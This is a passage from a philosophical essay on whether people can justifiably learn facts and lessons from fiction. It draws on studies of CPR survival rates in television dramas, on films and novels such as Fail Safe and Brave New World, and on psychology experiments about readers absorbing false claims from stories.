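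*Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) partly addresses this problem by comparing injured characters with injured patients and ill characters with ill patients. Characters recovered well in 32% of arrests with medical causes, compared with 6.9% in reality, and in 29% of arrests caused by injury, compared with 3.2%. So the large number of injuries on television does not explain the gap. Age may explain some of it, since 51% of real patients with medical causes were 65 or older, compared with 8.5% of the characters.

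Other researchers have counted cardiac arrests in different programs and countries. The USC Davis School of Gerontology reported a 2015 study of *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* by Jaclyn Portanova, Susan Enguídanos and colleagues. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* (Padrao, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) covers three Brazilian series, and *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) covers four Chinese ones. The most recent, *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026), covers an American drama that critics have praised for its realism.

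| Count | Episodes | Arrests | Survival on screen | Real survival, as the researchers give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diem and colleagues | 97 | 60 | 77% revived; 37% to 67% went home | At most 40% revived; 2–30% (outside hospital) or 6.5–15% (inside) went home |
| USC Davis School of Gerontology | 91 | 46 | Nearly 70% revived; half went home | Under 37% revived; about 13% went home |
| Bitter and colleagues | 123 | 106 | Good recovery in 32% (medical) and 29% (injury) | 6.9% and 3.2% |
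| Padrao and colleagues | 115 | 59 | 43% survived arrests in hospital | 17% |
| Zhou and Feng | 159 | 39 | 51% revived; at least 18% went home | In hospital, 25–45.5% revived; 9.1–20.1% went home |
| Kulyk and colleagues | 30 | 17 | 56% revived; 46% of those with a known outcome went home | About 10% (outside hospital) or 25% (inside) survived |

Most of these dramas exaggerate survival, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Zhou and Feng report a long-term survival rate of 35%, but this counts only the 20 patients whom doctors revived, 7 of whom survived long term. Those 7 are 18% of all 39 arrests, which is within the real range for Chinese hospitals. Several patients' fates are unknown, so the true share could be a third or more. The rate for *The Pitt* is based on only 13 patients, so a few different storylines would have changed it a great deal.

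Television can also understate how often CPR works. Kulyk and colleagues cite a 2014 count of 96 arrests in *Star Trek*, in which only 11 patients (12%) revived. Doctors and paramedics in Europe revive about a third of patients whose hearts stop outside a hospital. Yet Lantos (2022), looking back on the 1996 paper, wrote that CPR worked better than in real life even in dramas like *Star Trek*. Viewers cannot assume that every series is too optimistic, because a death can also serve the plot.

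### What a consultant can check

The same series can be much more accurate about drugs than about survival. In the Brazilian dramas, characters gave the wrong drug in only 3 of 59 arrests, and they gave epinephrine, a standard drug for cardiac arrest, in 31. A viewer would be right to conclude that doctors use epinephrine to treat cardiac arrest, but badly wrong to conclude that nearly half of patients survive an arrest in hospital. In *The Pitt*, too, the drugs suited the patient's heart rhythm, and nobody shocked a patient whose heart had no electrical activity.

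The actors' technique was worse. Characters compressed the chest at the right speed in 19% of the cases that Kulyk and colleagues could assess in *The Pitt*, 36% of the Brazilian arrests and 28% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese dramas averaged 142 compressions a minute, while guidelines recommend 100 to 120. All four Chinese dramas had medical consultants, and Zhou and Feng recommend that consultants attend filming as well as review scripts. Drugs may be shown more accurately because their names are in the script, where a consultant can correct them, while the speed of compressions depends on what the actor does during filming. Some errors are also unavoidable, since actors cannot safely press hard enough on a healthy colleague's chest.

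A consultant reviewing a script would find it even harder to correct a survival rate, because no line in the script states one. The consultant can say whether a particular patient could live, and the answer may be yes every time. The error appears only when someone counts the survivors across many scenes. Writers also decide each patient's fate to suit the story. Padrao and colleagues found no link between how many mistakes the characters made during a resuscitation and whether the patient recovered well. We would expect that if writers choose who lives for the sake of the plot, although 59 arrests are too few to rule out a modest link.

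Viewers of the Brazilian dramas are therefore like readers of Mantel, who can trust her about Anne Boleyn's trial but not about Boleyn's character. Even claims about drugs are not always reliable. Kulyk and colleagues also cite a 2014 count of 136 resuscitations on *ER*, in which characters used epinephrine incorrectly in 49% of cases and amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, in 76%. Incorrect use may include giving a drug at the wrong time or leaving it out, as well as choosing the wrong one. In the Brazilian dramas, characters left out a drug or gave too much in half of the 36 arrests that a shock could not treat. Viewers can more safely trust these scenes about what a drug is for than about when to give it.

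Some mistakes repeat advice that was once correct. In 2008 the American Heart Association endorsed hands-only CPR, in which an untrained bystander calls for help and compresses the chest without giving breaths. According to HealthDay's *TV Programs Mischaracterize Who Likely Needs CPR and Where* (2026), Ore Fawole and colleagues studied 169 episodes that came out after that change. In 54 of them, someone without medical training gave CPR outside a hospital. The rescuer followed the new method correctly in only 16 of those 54 (30%) and gave breaths in 26. A writer could have learned the older method in a first-aid class and copied it faithfully, much as Vidal seems to have relied on out-of-date evidence about Lincoln.

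Only about 20% of the televised arrests happened at home, whereas UPMC's *What TV Gets Wrong* (2026), a press release from a medical center affiliated with the researchers' university, puts the real figure at 80%. People do sometimes collapse in public, so these scenes mislead only viewers who take them as typical.

### True rescues and false odds

*Rescue 911* shows that a program can give a false idea of how often something happens without inventing anything important. All 18 patients survived because the producers chose rescues that had succeeded. If real survival had been 2% or 30%, the program would still have shown 100%. The rate shown therefore does not depend on the facts in the way that non-accidental truth requires, although the account of each rescue can.

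One episode features a young man who was struck by lightning outside his home. His heart had no electrical activity for 30 minutes, and his wife recalled hearing that he had a 1% chance of functioning normally if he lived. He recovered completely. A viewer can reasonably conclude that people sometimes recover from such an arrest, but the episode is no evidence of how often they do.

The doctors' statements are better evidence. People on the program called the patient's survival a miracle in 10 of the 18 cases, and in those cases the real doctors described how pessimistic they had been. Like the survivor's story in *Fearless*, these episodes present the outcome as extraordinary. But viewers who repeatedly see doctors give up hope and turn out to be wrong might conclude that doctors are usually too pessimistic. That would be the same mistake, because the producers left out the patients about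 whom the doctors were right.

Stokke's argument concerns made-up statements, so it does not cover this problem. Knowing that a program is nonfiction gives viewers a reason to believe that its events happened, but to learn how often such events happen, they also need to know how the producers chose them. The same problem arises when a novelist bases every scene on a real case but picks only the most dramatic ones.

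### Two ways to justify a belief from fiction

In *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction*, Jones (2019) is more pessimistic than Stokke about whether readers have the evidence they need. Jones argues that the justification for a belief picked up from fiction must come either from outside the story or from a reason to think the story's world resembles ours.

Jones calls the first route "fiction suggests – real world attests". After reading Geraldine Brooks's novel *Caleb's Crossing*, for example, Jones believed that the Puritans often drank small beer, a weak beer, for breakfast, but did not know it until an expert source confirmed it. Readers can also come across confirmation by chance, or piece it together from what they already remember. But if the evidence would have reached them anyway, Jones doubts that the novel has taught them anything. This route is safe, but few readers take the trouble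 to check.

The second route is a "resemblance shortcut", which lets readers skip the checking. One version relies on analogy. Jhumpa Lahiri's novel about Indian radicals in the 1970s matches the historical record in many ways, so a reader might infer that it is also accurate in implying that police summarily executed dissidents. Jones accepts that such reasoning can work but thinks readers can seldom use it. They must already know a good deal about the subject to judge the resemblance, and that leaves less for them to learn from the novel.

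Stories also differ from life in ways that make them more exciting. Jones's example is police dramas, in which tiny pieces of evidence routinely lead to an arrest and a conviction. In reality, investigators often struggle to find anything useful at a crime scene. This is the same kind of error as the one about survival rates, since a crime drama could describe a forensic test perfectly and still mislead viewers about how often such tests identify the culprit.

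The counts of resuscitations are another reason for caution about analogy. Accuracy in one respect is weak evidence of accuracy in another when the two have different causes. If *The Pitt* is right about ten drugs, it is probably right about the eleventh, because the same people presumably checked them all. But their work is little evidence that the show's survival rate is realistic, because who survives depends on what the writers want to happen. Viewers who infer from realistic equipment that the odds of survival are realistic too are using Jones's shortcut where it is least reliable.

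Another version of the shortcut is to trust the author. Jones found William Kennedy's novels about Albany, New York, a marvelous guide to the city's history, and worked hard to corroborate them. But when Jones asked at a book signing what a novelist was allowed to change, Kennedy replied, "you can change anything". Jones adds that relying on genre is no safer, because an author who usually follows a convention can break it at any time.

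This shows that readers have no guarantee, but they can be justified without one. Kennedy described what novelists may do, but not how often he does it. If he seldom moves a building, a reader who knows this has good evidence about where the buildings stood.

It can still be hard to say which track record matters. Philosophers who think that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process face the generality problem. The same process can be described as broadly as "reading fiction", which is unreliable, or as narrowly as "reading this particular true sentence", which can never fail. Jones points out that nobody has found a general rule for choosing a level in between. The counts don't provide one, but they suggest a practical approach of grouping claims that are accurate or inaccurate for the same reasons. "Drugs that characters name in dramas with medical consultants" is a more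 useful group than "facts in medical dramas". A viewer who knows how often claims in the narrower group are accurate also has evidence in the traditional sense that Jones prefers.

### A simple model

A formula can show how the origin of a claim affects what a reader should believe. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are made up rather than measured. For claims of a given kind in works of a given kind, let:

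- c be the share that the author takes from the record,
- a be the chance that a claim taken from the record is true, and
- b be the chance that an invented claim happens to be true.

The chance that a stated claim is true is then c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose a character in a carefully researched drama names the drug for a particular condition. Almost all such claims come from the record, and a drug chosen at random would rarely be right, so we might set c and a at 0.95 and b at 0.05. The result is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the viewer can reasonably believe the claim.

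Now suppose the same drama conveys that most people with a certain injury survive. Writers usually decide this for the sake of the plot, so c might be only 0.1. Even when they draw on real cases, they may pick remarkable ones, so a might be 0.7. If b is 0.3, the result is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34.

Although the second result is low, the drama still gives the viewer a slight reason to believe the claim. We can see this by rewriting the formula as b + c × (a − b). If writers invent without regard to the facts, inventing a claim makes it no more or less likely to be true. So b is roughly the probability that the viewer should have given the claim before watching, and c × (a − b) is how much the drama changes that probability. The drama raises it by 0.855 for the drug, from 0.05 to 0.905, but by only 0.04 for the injury, from 0.30 to 0.34.

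A low c therefore leaves viewers roughly where they began, as an undercutting defeater does. If they then learned that this drama took 95% of such claims from medical records, and a and b stayed the same, the probability would rise to 0.68. But it could not rise above 0.7, because taking a claim from the record helps only as much as the record is accurate. If a writer faithfully copies an old first-aid manual, for example, c is high but a is low.

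The model also assumes that writers invent without regard to the facts. If they prefer surprising claims, their inventions will be false more often than chance would suggest, and b will be lower than the viewer's starting probability. The claim's appearance in the drama could then be evidence against it. Someone who knows that American hospital dramas have consistently exaggerated survival has some reason to think the real rate is lower than the one in the next such drama, not just a reason to ignore that drama's rate.

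## Fail Safe and An Enemy of the People: general lessons from invented events

Viewers of a hospital drama form an impression of how often patients survive from the invented patients they see, even if no character states it. People also draw general conclusions from a single invented event. In the film *Fail Safe* (1964), American bombers are sent by accident to attack the Soviet Union, and a viewer may conclude that a nuclear war could start this way. The viewer reaches that conclusion by thinking the story through, a process that Gendler compared to a factory.

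### A war that could not have started that way

Currie and colleagues explain why an invented accident can be informative. People who want to know what might go wrong with a plan can't afford to wait until it does. They imagine events that follow the plan but end badly, and then revise the plan. *Fail Safe* does this for the controls on American bombers, which depended partly on automatic systems and partly on human decisions. A viewer might reason as follows:

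1. The real controls work as the film depicts them.
2. Under such controls, certain failures would send bombers to the Soviet Union without anyone having decided on war.
3. Failures of that kind could really happen.
4. An accidental nuclear war is therefore more likely than the viewer had thought.

Viewers can check the second step by following the plot and looking for a point where someone would have stopped the bombers. They can judge the third from ordinary experience of machines and people. But hardly any know how the Air Force controlled its bombers, so they have to rely on the filmmakers for the first step. That step is a background claim, and Currie and colleagues report wide agreement that the film gets it wrong.

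The viewer's own experience supplies only part of what this reasoning needs, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than the filmmakers' knowledge of the Air Force. A viewer who learns of the filmmakers' mistake should return to roughly the estimate of the likelihood of accidental war they had before seeing the film, because the mistake undercuts their reasoning without showing that such a war is unlikely. Before learning of it, they may have been justified in holding the higher estimate, if they had good reason to think the filmmakers had done their research.

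Part of the lesson still holds, because a control system with the features shown in the film would be dangerous whether or not the United States ever had one. Anyone designing such a system would want to know that. Currie and colleagues suggest that, because some failure is a realistic possibility, the film may also still be valuable as a vivid portrayal of what would follow. But viewers already knew what nuclear weapons do to cities and that complicated systems sometimes break down, so although the film can make them take these facts more seriously, it isn't their evidence for them.

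Currie and colleagues add that *Dr. Strangelove*, a satire on the same subject, perhaps makes the point better, because it is so absurd that viewers don't question its realism. A lesson that depends on fewer background claims is harder to refute, but also less useful. *Dr. Strangelove* could only have made an officer more worried, whereas *Fail Safe*, if it had been accurate, could have shown the officer which safeguard to fix.

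### Evidence that readers already have

A story with mistaken background claims can still teach people a lesson if they have their own evidence for that lesson. Lewis writes that fiction "cannot take the place of nonfictional evidence", but it can draw attention to evidence that people have never used.

Suppose a viewer of *Fail Safe* has worked in offices for years and has often seen people follow a procedure after it stopped making sense. Watching the bomber crew stick to their orders, the viewer may realize for the first time how common this is. The viewer's experience in offices justifies that belief, so it remains justified even if the film is wrong about the Air Force.

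Sometimes a story also provides a concept. Lewis's example is the word "schlemiel", for a person whose life strikingly resembles that of a fictional character named Schlemiel. People who know the story can use the word to state truths they had no other practical way to express. Others then pick up the word, as Lewis did without knowing the story.

Lewis warns that the same process can spread errors. If people have stored up plenty of misleading evidence, some falsehoods "need only be stated to be believed". For example, someone who watched *Rescue 911* often saw patients survive after doctors had lost hope. If this person then reads a novel in which a doctor gives up on a patient too soon, they may find it obvious that doctors often do this, which feels exactly like noticing a truth.

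The claim fits readers' evidence, so they can detect the error only by asking where that evidence came from. A person's impressions of office life probably come from offices, but most people's impressions of battles and murder trials come largely from film and television.

Lewis also thought that a story could show that something is possible. Lewis was unsure whether a beggar could be dignified, and suggested that a sufficiently detailed story about a dignified beggar would prove that one could. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, replies that nobody needs a story for this, since there seem to be real dignified beggars. That is a fair point about beggars, but it doesn't apply to possibilities that nobody has encountered.

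Those depend entirely on whether the story is consistent, and another of Lewis's warnings is about inconsistency. Doyle's Dr. Watson has a single war wound, but one passage puts it in his shoulder and another in his leg. Lewis suggests dividing an inconsistent story into consistent parts and counting a claim as true in the story if it is true in at least one part. In the Holmes stories, it is then true that the wound is in Watson's shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not true that he has wounds in both.

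This inconsistency is harmless, but others are harder to notice. Lewis believed that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through. Readers who combine the two conceptions could end up believing in an impossible kind of time travel, even if each conception makes sense separately. A thriller could mislead people about bombers in the same way. Suppose the accident depends on a safety switch being fully automatic in one chapter and on an officer forgetting to press it in another. Readers might find both chapters convincing and conclude that such an accident could happen, although no switch could work in both ways.

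### Whether Ibsen gives us a reason

Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882) leads its audience toward a moral conclusion. Dr. Stockmann discovers that the water at his town's baths is contaminated. The town depends on the baths for income, and its leaders, then most of its citizens, turn against him.

Currie and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who argues that Ibsen would have written the play differently if he had not meant to warn against "majority thinking and the herd instinct". Some characters reject this view, but the play as a whole makes following one's own conscience attractive, so the audience can work out what Ibsen believed. But many philosophers who would take an author's word for a date think it too passive to adopt a moral opinion that way. To justify the audience in agreeing with Ibsen, the play has to give them a reason.

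A character may state a good argument, which the audience can judge like any other. Or the events themselves may provide a reason, by showing how selfish or short-sighted people arrive at positions with plainly unacceptable consequences. An obvious objection is that Ibsen made these people up, and imaginary behavior seems no better as evidence than imaginary observations in science.

Lewis's point about unused evidence partly answers this. Most adults have met people who refused to believe something because believing it would have cost them money. They can recognize the same thing in Ibsen's townspeople, and their own experience supports the general claim.

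The worry that the play persuades people by other means is harder to answer. An author can make an opinion attractive by giving it to a likable character, even though the character's likability is no reason to think the opinion true. Currie and colleagues connect this with what psychologists call the halo effect. For example, people tend to rate physically attractive people as more intelligent.

Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, points out that feelings can be appropriate to a story without being a good guide to life. If a documentary is so beautiful that viewers enjoy the injustice it records, their pleasure is unjustified, because they are watching to learn the truth. The same pleasure in an invented scene can be justified as part of engaging properly with the work. Admiring Stockmann may be the right response to Ibsen's play, but that would not show that real people who behave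 like him deserve admiration.

Currie and colleagues reply that ordinary moral persuasion is also full of rhetoric. They add that readers can put a book down and think, which is harder while someone is speaking to them with an air of authority. This is true, but it shows only that fiction may be no worse than a speech.

We can try to separate Ibsen's reasons from his rhetoric by imagining a version of the play with the same speeches, in which a later test finds that the water was clean all along. Stockmann would have nearly ruined the town over a mistake, and audiences would probably think less of people who defy the majority. But they would have no more evidence about such people than Ibsen's audiences have, because in both versions the playwright decides whether the doctor is right. The play is therefore no evidence that lone dissenters are usually right. It better supports the claim that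 people may ignore evidence when it threatens their income, because the townspeople do this in both versions.

The play may also be useful to people who already agree with it. Currie and colleagues mention *The Third Man*, a film whose message might be that we should not support our friends when they do evil things. Most people would agree with this, but they may be tempted to ignore it when their own friend is involved. A vivid reminder can help them act on what they already believe.

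Audiences can also learn about themselves. In *Fiction, Self-Knowledge and Knowledge of the Self*, Köppe and Langkau discuss readers of Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird* who notice that they pity the character Boo Radley. This gives them some evidence that they tend to pity people in circumstances like his. Unlike the evidence Lewis described, this evidence is new, because the reader's response is a real event even though Radley is invented. It can be misleading, since a cowardly person may feel brave while reading about the hunt for Dracula. Köppe and Langkau answer that we can have stronger evidence to the contrary. Someone who has always run from danger should give that more weight than how they felt while reading *Dracula*.

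### Novels as thought experiments

Scientists and philosophers sometimes use thought experiments to learn from invented situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* takes the central question to be how we can learn about reality just by thinking. Galileo's argument about falling objects is a famous example. Followers of Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster than lighter ones. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. This contradiction reveals a problem with the view without a physical experiment.

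The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that some novels work in a similar way. Jane Austen said that "three or four families in a country village" were the very thing to work on. Elgin says that limiting the cast let Austen follow the effects of a few factors that usually go unnoticed in everyday life. If this is right, readers learn from watching the characters and do not have to rely on Austen's opinions.

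Green finds an argument of this kind in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, about a future state that supplies its citizens with drugs and constant pleasure. The target is hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges actions and institutions by how much pleasure they produce. In Plumer's summary, Green's version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a society organized itself according to hedonistic utilitarianism.
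2. Its people would lack freedom of thought and expression, and could not learn to reflect critically on their surroundings.
3. Life there would be intolerable for everyone except those who had lost the capacity for these things.
4. Such a world would therefore be unacceptable.
5. Hedonistic utilitarianism is therefore wrong about how to achieve happiness.

The second step is as important here as the bomber controls are in *Fail Safe*, and Huxley made it true in the novel by inventing a society in which pleasure leaves no room for freedom. A utilitarian could answer that people are happier when they are free, so a society that really followed the theory would protect their freedom. The last step is also doubtful, because most of Huxley's citizens are content, and a world can be unacceptable without being unhappy. The novel raises these questions well, but readers need evidence from outside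 it to answer them.

Plumer has a different objection. Green defines literary cognitivism as the view that readers can gain knowledge from literary fiction, and that its being fictional plays a crucial part in how they gain it. Plumer likes this definition, because without the second condition a few accurate facts in a historical novel would prove cognitivism true. But Plumer doubts that *Brave New World* meets that condition. For all anyone knows, some society has organized itself like the one in the novel or will do so, in which case Huxley's main supposition is not really contrary to fact.

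Plumer thinks the best case for cognitivism is that stories can make us aware of possibilities that never come about but help us understand what does. Robert Harris's novel *Fatherland*, for example, is set in 1964, after Germany has won the war in Europe, and thinking about what might have happened is one way to understand why things happened as they did. But Plumer warns that some stories that seem possible are not. The people in Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* regularly change gender, biologically and otherwise. If human nature rules this out, we cannot learn from the novel what human life would be like with such changes.

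Green's condition matters more for deciding whether fiction has a cognitive value of its own than for deciding whether a belief is justified, because evidence doesn't become weaker when it is also available in a history book.

Currie's doubts concern the reader more directly. Currie (2016), in *Models As Fictions, Fictions As Models*, compares novels with scientific models, which also leave things out and describe things that do not exist. A model that predicts Mercury's path around the sun covers the whole orbit, whereas a novelist describes the dramatic moments and skips much of what happens between them, relying on the story's momentum to carry readers over the gaps. Austen's focus on a few families is also unusual, since most long novels make life more complicated and surprising than it is because their authors have to keep readers interested.

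Currie also observes that once scientists have written down a model's equations, the equations determine what happens in it. Galileo similarly could not choose what followed from tying the stones together. A novelist, however, keeps control of what happens. Austen could choose whom her heroines married, and if a character acts on a thought, it is because the author chose that, perhaps to set up a later scene. This seems to be the most serious of Currie's objections, and it is the problem that came up with Ibsen's contaminated water.

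Currie doubts that readers can tell when a character's choice is true to life, because the feeling that something is true is unreliable. People have more confidence in a saying when it rhymes, for example, though rhyming sayings are no more likely to be true. Vivid characters and well-placed emotional scenes plausibly have a similar effect. Scientific institutions reward successful predictions, but literary prizes do not require a work to pass a test of psychological accuracy.

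Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* illustrates the difficulty. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum admires how James shows Maggie Verver and her father coming to understand each other. Currie and colleagues object that we cannot check whether people would really behave like this, and that James's late style is so demanding that readers may have little attention left to judge. *Fail Safe* was wrong, but it is easier to check. It describes a specific mechanism, so people who knew the real procedures could find the mistake.

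Some philosophers think a story's complexity is an advantage. *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) argues that long, emotional stories with seemingly irrelevant details allow people to appraise the consequences of a philosophical idea better than a bare thought experiment. A two-line description of a society devoted to pleasure might never prompt anyone to ask what its citizens do with their grief. But Borstner and Todorović, in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject Elgin's claim that fictions are thought experiments, partly because they think the analogy with scientific experiments fails. Plumer agrees that the two differ severely, since the precision that makes a thought experiment good tends to make a story bad.

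*Miščević On Thought Experiments* takes a middle position, arguing that some works of literature count as thought experiments under the philosopher Nenad Miščević's definition. For a reader, whether a work counts as one probably matters less than what its details contribute. Details help when the reader knows enough to judge them, as most people do with grief, but details the reader can't judge, such as the equipment in a bomber's cockpit, may only make a mistaken story more convincing.

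In an interview, *Conversation with Greg Currie* (Ichino 2024), Currie says that many objections stand in the way of establishing that complex fiction teaches us about the mind or morality, but does not claim to have shown that literature teaches nothing. Currie thinks it more promising to ask whether fiction improves skills such as empathy. Currie and several colleagues reanalyzed data from 130 studies with over thirty thousand participants and found that reading fiction had small cognitive benefits, larger than those of reading nonfiction. The improvement after reading a short story may be temporary, and the link between these benefits and a lifetime of reading may be only a correlation. A reader whose empathy has improved slightly could still be wrong to accept what a particular novel implies about people.

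### Triviality, value and understanding

A general lesson may not be worth much even when a reader is right to accept it. *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect* quotes Stolnitz's summary of the truth in *Pride and Prejudice*: "stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". Stolnitz asked whether this could really be all that one of the world's great novels had to offer.

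Stolnitz also thought it revealing that people often speak of artistic truth but much less often of artistic knowledge. Scientists have methods for arriving at the inverse square law, and historians have documents that show when Caesar died, but there is no such method for finding artistic truths. Some people believe the findings of science and others distrust them, but nobody has heard of "artistic believers".

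It is also unclear whether the sentence about pride and prejudice means that these faults sometimes keep people apart or that they usually do. Nearly everyone already knew that they sometimes do. The claim that they usually do is more interesting, but one invented couple is no evidence for it.

Lewis's account offers a partial defense, since a claim can seem obvious once stated even if few people had thought of it before. The lesson of *Fail Safe* may be new to the office worker who watches it, but a lesson about pride is hardly new to anyone who has heard a proverb on the subject. For familiar lessons, cognitivists do better to argue that the novel gives readers more than a sentence stating the lesson would.

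*The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect* takes this approach. It borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a climber stops halfway up a mountain, imagines getting stuck on one route, and chooses another. Readers can do something similar by imagining themselves in the position of a character such as Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who feels trapped in her marriage. They may get an idea of what to do in a similar situation, which they can test if they ever face one. Stolnitz could fairly answer that the idea is only a hypothesis until then, and that its confirmation would come from experience rather than from the novel.

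Theodore Dreiser's novel *Sister Carrie* helps explain why Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen deny that fiction's value as literature lies in what it teaches. Early in the book, Dreiser writes that a girl who leaves home at eighteen either falls into "saving hands" and becomes better or quickly becomes worse. This gives readers a standard by which to follow Carrie's progress in Chicago. For Lamarque and Olsen, appreciating the novel as literature means asking how well Dreiser develops such themes, not whether they are true. *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect* replies that ordinary readers appreciate literature too, and that they often consider how a theme applies to their own lives.

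Lamarque and Olsen give readers a reason for caution, even if they are wrong about literary value. If Dreiser's sentence is there mainly to organize the novel, its presence is weak evidence that it is true. The sentence is plainly false as a claim about every girl who leaves home at eighteen.

Many cognitivists now say that fiction gives readers understanding rather than knowledge. Currie and colleagues explain that people can know that something is true without understanding it. Understanding an event partly means being able to judge how things would have gone if it had been slightly different. A reader who understands why Elizabeth Bennet rejects Mr. Darcy's first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* can say what he would have had to do differently for her to accept. Some philosophers think that such understanding is just more knowledge, while others think it also involves an ability.

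Someone can understand a story without understanding the real world. An engineer could study *Fail Safe* until they knew exactly which change to the controls would have prevented the attack, and still be wrong about how to make real bombers safer. This supports Friend's view that we cannot explain several of fiction's other cognitive benefits without explaining how people learn facts from it. Readers of Austen are better placed than the engineer because they know more about proud people than most filmgoers know about bombers, so they are more likely to notice if she gets something wrong.

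## Experiments on readers: whether credulity removes the right to believe

Readers of Austen know enough about proud people to catch her mistakes about them, but they have to be alert to do so. Psychologists have tested how alert readers are by putting false claims in stories and questioning people afterwards. The results are discouraging. If readers believe false claims in stories as easily as true ones, it is hard to see how even the true beliefs they get from stories could count as knowledge, although Hazlett writes that everyone except Plato agrees that people can gain knowledge from fiction.

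### True and false facts in the same story

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, reported three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then took a general knowledge test after a short delay. People were more likely to answer correctly if they had read the correct fact in a story, and more likely to give a particular wrong answer if they had read that one. This happened with both well-known and obscure facts, and the effect grew when people reread the stories.

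The participants knew that they were using the stories. But reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people seldom gave without reading the story. Stokke argues that a claim's appearance in fiction is a reason to doubt it unless the reader has further evidence. Someone who thinks "I read that in a story, but I knew it anyway" seems to have such evidence, but for many of these wrong answers, reading the story had created the illusion of already knowing them.

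Knowing the right answer does not fully protect readers either. In an experiment described in *More than true or false*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2013) first asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, the participants read stories containing plausible errors about these facts and then answered the questions again. According to *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023), people who knew they were reading fiction still came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

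Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to make readers more careful. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, describe the first of Marsh and Fazio's three experiments. Each participant read four stories that each mentioned eight facts. In earlier research, about 70% of people had known four of these facts and about 15% had known the other four. The stories stated half the facts correctly and half incorrectly. For example, a speaker calls the main tool for navigating by the stars a sextant in one version and a compass in the other.

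The researchers warned some participants, either before they read the stories or just before the test, that authors often take liberties with facts and that some of the information might be wrong. They also told people not to guess. Those who were warned made fewer mistakes on the test overall, but they were no less likely to repeat the errors they had read.

In the second experiment, everyone received a warning, and some people read versions written for sixth-graders, which should have left them more attention for spotting errors. They repeated as many errors as the other readers. In the third experiment, participants had to check for errors after every sentence. This reduced the number they repeated, but Dreyer (2013) reports that they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

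A general warning is of limited use to a reader who has never heard of a sextant, because it gives a reason to doubt every fact in the story but no way to tell which ones are wrong. The careful response would have been to leave the question blank, but the warnings did not lead people to do this with the errors they had read. Readers had less excuse for repeating errors about facts that most people know.

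### Whether it helps to know that a story is fiction

Readers don't seem to treat a story's being fiction as a reason to doubt its claims. Currie and colleagues report that Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig found in 1999 that people were more likely to accept false claims from a story, such as that mental illness is contagious, when they thought it was fiction than when they read it as nonfiction. Perhaps people check claims more carefully when they expect facts than when they expect a story.

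Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) found that labeling a story as fiction made little difference to what readers believed afterwards. Participants in their first experiment read about a young girl who goes shopping with her sister and is fatally stabbed by a patient who has escaped from a psychiatric facility. Some saw the text labeled as a short story in which any resemblance to real people was coincidental, while others saw it laid out as a newspaper report. Everyone then rated statements, including that malls are not safe and that psychiatric patients should not be left unsupervised. The two groups gave similar answers, even when Green and Brock counted only the people who remembered correctly whether the text was fiction.

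Absorption in the story, which psychologists call transportation, did predict people's answers. The more absorbed readers agreed more with the statements that fitted the story. People who already held these opinions might have found the story more absorbing, so Green and Brock had another fifty people answer the same questions five to nine weeks before reading it. Their earlier opinions did not predict how absorbed they became.

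*When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger online experiment in which 1,742 people read a story introduced as based on either true or fictional events. The introduction made no difference to how they read it. The experiment did not test what they believed afterwards, but it suggests that people don't automatically read more critically when they know something is invented.

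Green and Brock's result reflects less badly on readers than it seems to. A single murder is very weak evidence that malls are dangerous, even if it really happened, so people who thought they were reading a newspaper had little more reason to fear malls than people who thought they were reading a short story. Their mistake was to generalize from one striking case, as viewers of *Rescue 911* do if they judge the odds of survival from true rescues.

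Prentice and Gerrig's result is more serious. If a work of nonfiction implies that mental illness is contagious, that is at least some evidence for the claim, and a made-up story is weaker evidence, so readers should have been more willing to accept the claim from nonfiction, but they were not. Currie and colleagues still consider it an open question whether recognizing a work as fiction sometimes makes readers harder to persuade.

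### Weeks later

Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) found that false claims in a fictional story were more persuasive two weeks after people read it than they had been at first. One plausible explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember where they found it.

The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. Marsh and colleagues found that after a week the stories had the strongest effect on answers people had also given in the first session, so practice in answering may explain some of what looks like lasting belief. Currie and colleagues mention a 2001 study by Mollyann Brodie and colleagues in which people learned facts from fiction but did not retain them well.

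People do not always lose track of the source. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, found that fictional information affected people's judgments about the real world, but that people kept it partly separate in memory. Gander and colleagues likewise think that people usually remember what was fiction and what was not. They suggest that people do this by, for example, recalling where they learned something or reasoning that it is too strange to be real. Judging by strangeness helps people recognize that unicorns are fictional, but it works poorly for ordinary things such as compasses.

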